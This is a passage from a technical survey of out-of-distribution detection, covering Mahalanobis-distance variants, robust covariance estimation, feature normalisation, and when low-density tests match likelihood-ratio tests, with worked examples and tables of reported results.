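Even with more examples than features, the estimated covariance fits the training data too closely. Some directions have a small estimated variance only because the training examples happen to vary little there, and new examples vary more. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) demonstrated this in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* by drawing training and test points from the same Gaussian. On the training points, D² averages d by construction. On new points from the same distribution, the average is in theory about d·n/(n − d). With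 d = 2,000 features and n = 5,000 training points, that is about 3,300 instead of 2,000, so a threshold based on the training points would reject nearly every new point. With 20,000 training points, the average is about 2,200.

Maciejewski and colleagues also moved the Gaussian by 8 units to simulate out-of-distribution inputs. With 5,000 training points, the distance did not separate these from ordinary test points. They attribute this to estimation error, but the task would be hard even if μ and Σ were known exactly. With 2,000 features, the D² of ordinary points has a standard deviation of about 63, and a shift of 8 units raises the average by only 64. More data would help, but the two groups would still overlap heavily.

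Nearest-neighbour methods do not need a covariance matrix. One of them, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. LOF is about 1 when the two densities are similar and higher when the input is isolated. Because LOF measures relative density, a point inside a sparse cluster can get a normal score. In a simulation with two classes, 2,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, LOF reached an AUROC above 0.8, while the Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance reached about 0.5.

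This comparison favoured LOF in two ways. First, the covariance matrix Σ had no inverse, because 2,000 points are too few to determine it for 2,000 features after subtracting two class means. Second, the simulated features were independent with equal variance, so Euclidean distance, which LOF typically uses, was the right measure. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance came closer to LOF.

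### Shrinkage

Shrinkage makes Σ invertible by mixing the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α · (average variance) · I

Shrinkage moves the variance in every direction towards the average. If the average variance is 1 and α is 0.01, a variance of 10⁻¹² becomes 0.01, so a deviation of 0.001 adds 0.0001 to D² instead of a million. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator computes α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of Σ_shrunk, but the α that gives the most accurate covariance matrix may not be the best for detecting foreign inputs. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to a tied covariance and scores each detected object by its distance to the nearest class mean.

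Other methods simplify Σ in different ways. *COMBOOD* (2026) adds a constant to its diagonal, and a very large constant makes the ranking the same as for ordinary distance. Maciejewski and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the variances but ignores all correlations. *ReMaD* (2026) removes the directions with the smallest variances because it considers them mostly noise. The height and arm span example shows what each of these can cost:

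| Treatment of Σ | D² at (2, 2) | D² at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full covariance | 4.4 | 40 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | 4.7 | 28.6 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.5 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Variances only | 8 | 8 |
| Smallest-variance direction removed | 4.4 | 0 |

In the last row, the tall person with short arms looks average because the removed direction was the only one in which they were unusual. Removing a direction is safe only if foreign inputs are not unusual in that direction, and we usually cannot know this in advance.

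Shrinkage also makes D² depend on the features' units again. Recording one feature in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, so it dominates the average variance towards which the others shrink.

### Outliers that hide themselves

Contaminants in the training data, such as corrupted images or examples from the wrong source, can also distort the estimated mean and variance enough to go undetected. Suppose 80 measurements have mean 0 and variance 1, and another 20 are all at 10. Using the mean and variance of the 80, the contaminants have a D² of 100. But all 100 measurements together have mean 2 and variance 16.8, which gives the contaminants a D² of only 64/16.8 = 3.8. This is below 5.02, the 97.5% limit for one feature. Contaminants further away would also go undetected, because they would increase the variance too, and with 20% contamination their D² stays below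 4.

Statisticians call this masking. The opposite error is swamping, in which outliers distort the fit so much that ordinary observations look unusual. Hubert and colleagues demonstrate masking with 13 chemical measurements on each of 59 Italian wines of the same type. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines, while a robust version clearly separated seven from the rest.

The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). It selects the h observations, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning they fill the smallest ellipsoid. It then estimates μ and Σ from those observations alone and rescales Σ to make up for leaving out the rest. In the example above, with h set to half the data, all the selected measurements come from the main group. The estimated variance is therefore close to 1, and the contaminants'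 D² is again near 100.

Checking every subset would take too long, so the FastMCD algorithm starts by computing a mean and covariance from a small random subset. It then finds the h observations closest to that mean in Mahalanobis distance and recomputes the mean and covariance from those observations. Repeating this step never increases the determinant of the covariance, but the process can still settle on a poor subset. The algorithm therefore tries many random starts and keeps the result with the smallest determinant.

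Ignoring up to half of the data makes the estimate less precise. For Gaussian data with two features, Hubert and colleagues report an efficiency of 6% for the variance estimates, meaning the ordinary method would be equally precise with 6% of the data. They raise this to 45.5% by estimating again from every observation within the 97.5% limit. MCD also assumes that most of the data form a single group. If a class consists of two separate clusters with 60% and 40% of its examples, MCD can fit the larger cluster and treat the smaller one as outliers.

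MCD is also unsuitable for thousands of features. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five observations per feature. Maciejewski and colleagues found that, even above this ratio, MCD placed new points further from the fitted Gaussian, relative to the training points, than the ordinary estimate did. A regularised version applies shrinkage to each subset's covariance, and Hubert and colleagues report that it works well in simulations with 1,000 features.

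### Robust Density Estimation

Yoo and colleagues reduce the number of features before applying MCD, a method they call Robust Density Estimation (RDE). They use kernel principal component analysis, which describes each example by its similarity to the training examples and keeps the 100 directions in which these descriptions vary most. This removes the near-zero variances. They then fit a Gaussian to each class with MCD and flag inputs with low density.

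They tested RDE on adversarial texts, in which an attacker replaces words to change a classifier's answer while keeping the meaning. A plain Gaussian fit detected one attack on BERT's classification of film reviews with an AUROC of 0.945. Reducing the features with kernel principal component analysis raised the AUROC to 0.968, and adding MCD raised it to 0.977. The reduction helped in almost every test, but MCD slightly lowered the AUROC in some tests on news headlines.

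The reduction is nonlinear, so RDE may rank inputs by density in the 100 new coordinates differently from how density in the original features would rank them. The similarity measure, an RBF kernel, approaches zero far from the data, so all very distant inputs get nearly the same coordinates and score.

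## How well does the Mahalanobis distance work on neural network features?

The Mahalanobis distance is among the best ways to detect out-of-distribution images on some networks, but on others of similar accuracy it mistakes more than half of these images for in-distribution ones. Researchers first improved the method by changing the formula and the way they trained the network. In much of the work since 2025, they have used the features themselves to try to explain why the method's performance varies between networks.

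### From a softmax classifier to Gaussian classes

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the standard version for neural networks, which works on any trained classifier without changing it. The method passes the training images through the network, takes the features just before the final layer, and computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. A new image's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

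The reason for expecting Gaussian classes comes from Bayes' theorem. If the features z of each class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and a shared covariance Σ, the term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves

P(c|z) ∝ exp(w_cᵀz + b_c), with w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log P(c)

which is exactly the form of a softmax layer. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

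However, the converse doesn't hold, because class probabilities do not determine the density of the inputs or their features. Many different distributions fit the same softmax layer. Lee and colleagues checked the Gaussian fit by assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance, and the accuracy matched that of the softmax classifier on three datasets. But accuracy depends only on which class is nearest, so this result cannot show that the Gaussians give the right density.

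### Several layers and a small perturbation

Lee and colleagues extended the basic score by computing it at several layers, each with its own class means and covariance, because earlier layers often separated out-of-distribution images better than the last one did. The final score is a weighted sum of the layer scores, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution examples.

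Second, they changed every pixel slightly before scoring, in whichever direction brings the image closer to its nearest class:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓD²)

Here ε is the size of the change. The change also moves out-of-distribution images closer, so it helps only if in-distribution images move more, as they did in the paper's experiments. An earlier method, ODIN, similarly perturbs the image to raise its softmax confidence.

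The table gives results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The out-of-distribution images are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 0.983 | 7.7% |
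| Mahalanobis with several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The basic distance did better than softmax confidence but still accepted almost half of the house numbers. Most of the improvement came from the two additions, which require choosing ε and the layer weights. For these results, Lee and colleagues chose those values using a sample of the same foreign dataset they tested on.

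Users rarely know in advance which foreign inputs they will get, so Lee and colleagues also tuned the method on adversarial images, which are in-distribution images altered to fool the network. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, tuning on adversarial images instead of foreign ones raised the FPR95 on house numbers from 8.1% to 58.1%. The method still beat softmax confidence (79.7%) and ODIN tuned in the same way (87.8%), but its near-perfect results on this network depended on having examples of the foreign images.

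### Directions that the classifier ignores

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, asked why the method works despite its implausible assumption that all classes share the same covariance (a tied covariance). A softmax layer compares features with class weights mainly by direction, so each class tends to spread out along a ray from the origin. These rays point in different directions, so a tied covariance cannot describe the spread of every class.

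The first nine principal components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's 512 features accounted for about 70% of the variance. Principal components are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.

| Components | Classification accuracy | AUROC on house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 0.88 |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 0.94 |

The components differ slightly between the two columns because the distance subtracts the class means first. The nine components that suffice for classification were worse at detecting house numbers than the other 503, which did as well as the full set but barely helped to classify the images. Kamoi and Kobayashi also fitted a single Gaussian to all the features, ignoring the classes, and the AUROC did not change.

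These results weaken the case that a large distance means the label is uncertain. An image can be unusual in the 503 components while its class probabilities stay almost the same. A large distance is then good evidence that the image comes from outside the training distribution, but if the image belongs to one of the ten classes, the predicted label may well be right.

If the distance and softmax confidence use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by using a network trained on CIFAR-100 to detect out-of-distribution images from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. They did not tune the methods on those images. The softmax-based method ODIN reached an AUROC of 0.68 and the original Mahalanobis method 0.72, while ODIN combined with the single-Gaussian distance reached 0.86.

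### The relative Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the distance often fails on near-OOD images, which resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 photographs given to a network trained on CIFAR-100. In that example, the 120 feature-space directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets, while the remaining directions gave both about the same average distance.

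This is the opposite of what Kamoi and Kobayashi found. A plausible explanation is that house numbers differ from the training images in basic visual properties, while CIFAR-10 photographs differ mainly in subject matter. The directions that separate the training classes are better suited to detecting differences in subject matter.

Directions without any signal still add noise to D², which can hide the differences in the informative ones. Ren and colleagues remove most of this noise by subtracting a second distance:

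RMD = min_k D²_k − D²₀

D²_k is the squared distance to class k's Gaussian, and D²₀ is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. In a direction where all the classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians have the same variance, so their contributions cancel. The single Gaussian is much wider in directions where the class means are far apart, so subtracting D²₀ removes little there.

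Suppose one feature has the two clusters at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a second feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in both clusters:

| Input | D² to nearest class | D²₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), centre of a cluster | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| (0, 0), in the gap | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| (5, 10), unusual in the second feature | 100 | 100.96 | −0.96 |

The relative distance detects the input in the gap, but the third input gets the same score as the centre of a cluster, even though it is ten standard deviations from the centre of the nearest cluster. The relative distance is therefore not a measure of training density. Since −D²/2 is the log density of a Gaussian up to a constant,

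log p_k(z) − log p₀(z) = −½(D²_k − D²₀) + constant

The score is thus a likelihood ratio that measures how much better a class distribution fits the features than the overall distribution does. This difference can be large or small where the density is low.

Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on images, DNA sequences and CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. The table gives the AUROCs. Pre-trained networks were first trained on other, larger datasets, and fine-tuning trains them further on the in-distribution labels.

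| Network and task | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| Trained from scratch, DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Pre-trained vision transformer, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | – |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |
| Pre-trained BERT, CLINC | 0.755 | 0.920 | – |
| The same, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.970 |

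In these two cases, subtracting the second distance improved detection a lot before fine-tuning but made it slightly worse afterwards. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish between classes, which leaves less noise for the subtraction to cancel. For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance was only slightly better than softmax confidence.

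On DNA sequences, the plain distance got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs as the classifier improved, even though the architecture and training data stayed the same. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

Near-OOD detection remains difficult with the plain Mahalanobis distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.69 in tests with a small ResNet. Adjusting the covariance raised it to 0.80.

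### Feature collapse

No score computed from the features can separate two images if the network gives them the same features. Suppose the cat and dog network represents little more than the shape of an animal's ears. An airplane with a pointed tail could then get the same features as a cat. This is called feature collapse. The airplane's features would have high density, although the image itself may have very low density. Training on labels does not prevent collapse, because a network can discard every distinction that does not help tell cats from dogs and still be just as accurate.

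Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, try to keep different images apart by encouraging the network f to satisfy

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound prevents distinct images from getting the same features, and the upper bound limits how much a small change to an image can change its features.

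They combine spectral normalisation with residual connections to achieve this. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) defines spectral normalisation as repeatedly dividing each weight matrix during training by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A residual connection adds a block's input back to its output, so the block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c < 1, the block multiplies the distance between two inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. With c = 0.5, ten blocks can shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size, but not to zero.

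The lower bound still cannot hold for every pair of images, because any continuous function from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features gives some different images the same features. The constraint can make collapse less common, but it cannot rule it out.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) illustrates the effect with a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. The model was certain even far from the training data when it used an ordinary feed-forward network, but its uncertainty was close to ideal on the same dataset when the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation.

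Deep Deterministic Uncertainty is the DDU method from the half-moons and spirals experiments. It uses the total density of the constrained features as its measure of epistemic uncertainty. For aleatoric uncertainty, it uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when they are evenly spread. Mukhoti and colleagues compared its AUROC with that of an ensemble of five networks:

| Training data | Foreign data | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble |
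|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.944 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

A single network with DDU performed about as well as an ensemble of five, without tuning on out-of-distribution examples or perturbing the inputs. It matched an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

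Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and tested them on pictures of clothing. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older architectures but not in a ResNet with spectral normalisation. The architectures differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

In another experiment, the feature density of the digits rose as the training set grew, while softmax entropy stayed about the same. Mukhoti and colleagues consider this consistent with density measuring epistemic uncertainty. However, each network learned its own features, so the densities are in different coordinates and can't be compared directly. It would be fairer to test whether low-density inputs rise in the ranking when similar examples are added to the training data.

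### Why the length of the features matters

The Mahalanobis distance works well on some pre-trained ImageNet networks and badly on others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the difference to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors.

Vectors drawn from a Gaussian with many dimensions nearly all have about the same length. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the length is nearly always between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein compared the real features of SwinV2-B, an ImageNet network with 1,024 features, with samples from the fitted Gaussians. The lengths of the real feature vectors varied much more than those of the samples, both between and within classes. The spread of the features also differed from class to class, so a tied covariance was too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

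Long feature vectors tended to get large Mahalanobis distances and short ones small distances, whether or not the image was in-distribution. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of out-of-distribution images and got worse when they shortened them.

A Mahalanobis detector can accept a plain black image as in-distribution. An image with so little variation often produces weak activations throughout the network, and therefore a short feature vector. As the vector shrinks towards zero, its D² to class c approaches μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c, which doesn't depend on the image. If one class has a mean near the origin, this value is small, and the detector accepts the image even though it looks nothing like that class.

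Mahalanobis++ scales each feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distance, so the vectors differ only in direction. Müller and Hein tested it on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise and single colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The ordinary distance failed 5 of these tests on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a CLIP vision transformer. Mahalanobis++ failed none on any of the three networks.

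The gains on real photographs were also large. The table gives the FPR95 on NINCO, a dataset filtered to remove images of ImageNet classes, and the average FPR95 over five out-of-distribution datasets, including NINCO.

| Network | NINCO, before | NINCO, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
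| DeiT3-B | 52.5% | 38.8% | 39.8% | 32.5% |

Müller and Hein contrast these networks with a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a selected combination of data augmentation and regularisation. The transformer's feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. Before normalisation, its FPR95 on NINCO was 31.3%, far below SwinV2-B's, although it was less accurate on ImageNet (84.5% compared with 87.1%). Normalising its features raised its average FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%, perhaps because their length contained useful information.

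Normalisation helped on 41 of the 44 networks and lowered the average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. The exceptions were two augreg transformers and an ordinary ResNet-50. The FPR95 fell most, from 95.5% to 44.5%, for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls images of the same class together. Even with normalisation, a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images accepts about a third of foreign ones on average. A later method, *MahaVar* (2026), instead measures how much an input's distances to the class means vary.

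### Predicting success from in-distribution features

If the best treatment depends on the network, users need a way to choose it without out-of-distribution examples. To do this, the March 2026 version of *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* combines two quantities that require only in-distribution features.

The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, m, which is roughly the number of directions the data occupy around a typical point. If the data fill m dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows in proportion to r^m. The study estimates m from the distances to each point's 50 nearest neighbours. Even when a network has hundreds of features, m may be much smaller.

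The second quantity is the within-class spectral slope, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the tied covariance's variances, sorted from largest to smallest. With 768 features and a slope of −0.01, the largest variance on the line is about 2,100 times the smallest. A steeper slope means the variances are more unequal, so the smallest ones have more influence on D².

Across the networks in the study, a lower product m·|s| was associated with better detection by the plain, single-Gaussian and relative distances. Accuracy was a poor predictor of detection, as networks that were more than 10 percentage points more accurate did not necessarily detect foreign images better. For some networks, detection needed only the few directions with the largest variance, while for one vision transformer it worked best using mainly directions with small variance. Differences between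 networks, as well as between foreign images, may therefore help explain the conflicting results on house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs.

The study then generalises normalisation with a scaling exponent β:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

The direction of z stays the same, but its length becomes ‖z‖^(1−β). Features of length 10 and 40, for example, change as follows:

| β | New lengths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
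| −0.5 | 32 and 253 | 8 |
| 0 (original features) | 10 and 40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 and 6.3 | 2 |
| 1 (Mahalanobis++) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The rule for choosing β is to compute m·|s| for values of β from −2 to 2 and take the most pronounced turning point of the resulting curve. On 12 transformer networks, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the original features, 36.0% with fixed normalisation (β = 1) and 35.3% with the chosen β. The rule improves only slightly on fixed normalisation on average, but it can prevent normalisation from making detection worse. On one vision transformer, β = 1 raised the FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%. On an EVA02 network, however, the rule did worse than β = 1, at 39.5% compared with 38.2%.

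The rule is also hard to reconcile with the correlation across networks. Networks with lower values of m·|s| tend to have better detection, but within a single network the chosen turning point is often a maximum. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* acknowledges that the correlation across networks need not determine the best β for a given network. The product is a useful practical guide, but we don't yet have a simple explanation of why it works.

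### How far success transfers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores on the convolutional network VGG-13 and a fine-tuned vision transformer. They varied the training method and used four datasets of small images. A score does better on their measure if it rejects out-of-distribution images before correctly classified in-distribution ones.

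Normalised features beat the original ones in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer. This supports Müller and Hein, but even the normalised distance was rarely in the group of best scores. On ImageNet, however, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the plain distance was best in 6%. Its advantage over other scores thus depends on the dataset as well as the network.

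Training VGG-13 with a method that lets the network abstain for a fixed reward also brought the plain distance into the leading group for far-OOD images, where other scores otherwise dominated. On convolutional networks, projecting the features onto their main directions of variation improved the distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. This suggests that the small-variance directions that were so useful for detecting house numbers often add more noise than signal.

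Simple scores based on the softmax probabilities were best at a different task, finding misclassified images within the ordinary test set, on both architectures. So even if the Mahalanobis distance detects out-of-distribution images well on a given network, it may not detect that network's errors well.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work on a new network. They used eight measures of neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards their mean late in training. (Neural collapse concerns the training classes, unlike feature collapse, which concerns foreign inputs.) A predictor trained on VGG-13 networks chose a shortlist of scores for ResNet-18 networks. Using the best score on the shortlist instead of the strongest fixed choice reduced the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80%. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers,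 however, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the predictions were useful only between closely related convolutional networks.

The distance may work on one kind of change to the data and fail on another. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested it on altered recordings of brain activity. It did better than the other methods that start from a trained classifier when the recordings had a different sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. But when a filter removed the slow waves, it did worse than guessing, which means that the filtered recordings tended to be closer to the class means than ordinary ones. A good result on one network is therefore a reason to try the distance on another, but users need to test it on the new network with the kinds of change they expect.

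## When is a low-density test the same as an out-of-distribution test?

A low-density test is the best OOD test only under certain assumptions about the foreign density q(x). Calling the two tests equivalent can mean that they use the same score, that they solve the same task, or that no other test detects foreign inputs better. The first claim can hold without any assumptions, but the other two depend on q(x).

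### The same score

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on how a score ranks the inputs. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) that two scores have the same AUROC for every choice of in-distribution and out-distribution exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95. The scores −log p(x) and 1/p(x) are therefore interchangeable as detectors, and so is the squared Mahalanobis distance D² if p is a single Gaussian.

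A score ranks inputs the same way whether it is called epistemic uncertainty or an out-of-distribution score. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a common procedure, "reject or classify", that uses one number as both. It computes a measure of epistemic uncertainty, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and sets a threshold that 95% of ordinary inputs stay below. It then assigns every input above the threshold to an unknown class, which therefore includes 5% of the ordinary inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object that the procedure can reject inputs that are easy to classify, because it ignores the label probabilities when deciding what to reject.

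The same score can work better for one use than for the other. A person's height, for example, predicts shoe size much better than it predicts income.

Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the two tests equivalent by definition. Their ideal detector accepts exactly the inputs whose p(x) is above a threshold. They therefore score inputs by the sum of all the class densities, as DDU does, instead of the distance to the nearest class. This made almost no difference for a CIFAR-10 network, whose AUROC averaged over six foreign datasets was 0.9323 with the sum and 0.9324 with the nearest class. Because the definition doesn't involve q(x), a detector can be ideal in this sense and still miss most foreign inputs.

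### Low density as a classification problem

According to Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), the standard approach to novelty detection is to flag inputs with low density. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) show that finding the low-density region amounts to solving a classification problem. They compare the training distribution with a known reference distribution μ, such as a uniform distribution over a box that contains the data. Let h(x) be the density of the training distribution relative to μ. If h(x) = 3, training inputs are three times as concentrated around x as reference inputs. An input x counts as anomalous if h(x) is at most ρ, a threshold the user chooses.

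Now mix training inputs with artificial points drawn from μ, using ρ artificial points for every training input. With ρ = 0.25, for example, there are four training inputs for each artificial point. The probability that a point at x is a training input is

P(training | x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ)

This is above 1/2 exactly when h(x) is above ρ. So the best classifier for separating the two groups has its boundary at the edge of the low-density region. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a classifier's error rate approaches the minimum exactly when the region it rejects approaches the true low-density region.

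This result lets researchers compare detectors without examples of anomalies. They can't check an estimated region directly, because the true density is unknown, but they can count a detector's errors on held-out training inputs and new artificial points. Steinwart and colleagues did this for one computer's outgoing network traffic, recorded over 16 months, and described each hour by 12 features, such as the number of sessions and the average time per session. A support vector machine trained to separate the training inputs from uniform artificial points did about as well as a mixture of Gaussians. At nearly all thresholds, both did much better than a single Gaussian and a one-class support vector machine, which learns from the training inputs alone. But the comparison measured how well each method found low-density regions, which may differ from how well it detects intrusions.

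Steinwart and colleagues draw the same distinction. If users choose μ and ρ to define what they mean by an anomaly, the definition cannot be wrong. But if they want to recover a class that exists independently, such as intrusions, μ and ρ are guesses about that class. The correct μ would be the distribution of intrusions, and the correct ρ would be twice their share of all traffic. If 1% of traffic is intrusions, for example, an intrusion is at least as likely as normal traffic wherever the density of all traffic relative to that of intrusions is at most 0.02. With the wrong μ, a detector can find the low-density region almost perfectly and still be bad at finding intrusions.

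Most density estimators do not let the user choose μ. Gaussian mixtures, kernel estimates and nearest-neighbour estimates all implicitly use a uniform reference distribution.

### The best possible test

If q is known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives the best test. Among all tests that reject at most 5% of in-distribution inputs, the one that catches the most foreign inputs rejects those with the highest ratio

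q(x) / p(x)

Rejecting a region catches a share of the foreign inputs but also rejects a share of the in-distribution ones, and the ratio is the first share divided by the second. The best test therefore rejects the regions with the highest ratio first and stops when it has rejected 5% of in-distribution inputs.

The ranking doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are. If their share is π, the probability that an input at x is foreign is

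πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

For any π between 0 and 1, this rises with q(x)/p(x), although the probability itself can change a lot.

If q is constant over the region we consider, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is a constant divided by p(x). Ranking inputs by the ratio is then the same as ranking them by low density, so the low-density test is the best possible one. The two rankings also agree when q varies, as long as the ratio always rises when p(x) falls.

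### Two foreign bell curves

Suppose the training distribution is N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares two foreign distributions, one with the same mean but a variance of 9, and one with the same variance but a mean of 2.

| Input x | Training density p(x) | q/p if q = N(0, 9) | q/p if q = N(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 18 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
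| 1 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 18 | 55 |

Suppose the in-distribution density p is N(0, 1) and the out-of-distribution density q is N(0, 9). The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then ⅓ exp(4x²/9), which rises with distance from zero while p(x) falls. The low-density test and the out-of-distribution test therefore agree, even though q is not flat.

If the training distribution is N(0, 1) and foreign inputs follow N(2, 1), the ratio of foreign density to training density is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. If foreign inputs are as common as ordinary ones, an input at 2 is probably foreign, while an input at −3 almost certainly comes from the training distribution. But the training density is about 12 times lower at −3 than at 2, so a low-density test rejects −3 before 2.

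A density test that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96, including 48% of the foreign inputs. A ratio test with the same acceptance rate accepts everything below 1.64, including only 36% of the foreign inputs. The density test is still much better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio test. It does worse than the ratio test because half of the in-distribution inputs it rejects are on the left, where there are hardly any foreign inputs.

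Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the same two distributions to show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. Their model is a bell curve with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. With a mean of 0, the model fits the training data perfectly and gives the AUROC of 0.86. With a mean of −2, it fits the training data badly, but the inputs furthest from its mean are mostly on the right, where the foreign inputs are. The AUROC rises to 0.92, which is practically the best possible value, though Li and colleagues point out that the best mean for detection is minus infinity.

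Moving the mean to +2 would lower the AUROC to 0.14, so this trick requires knowing where the foreign inputs are. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign distributions are relevant. This is because, for any detector, the foreign inputs could all come from the region that gets the most ordinary scores. A test that uses p(x) alone also relies on an assumption about q, because it works well only if foreign inputs tend to lie where training inputs are rare.

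Researchers have often introduced likelihood ratios to fix density scores that fail. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the principled method in its own right. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this view, but users still have to choose the q in the numerator.

### Learning the ratio from foreign examples

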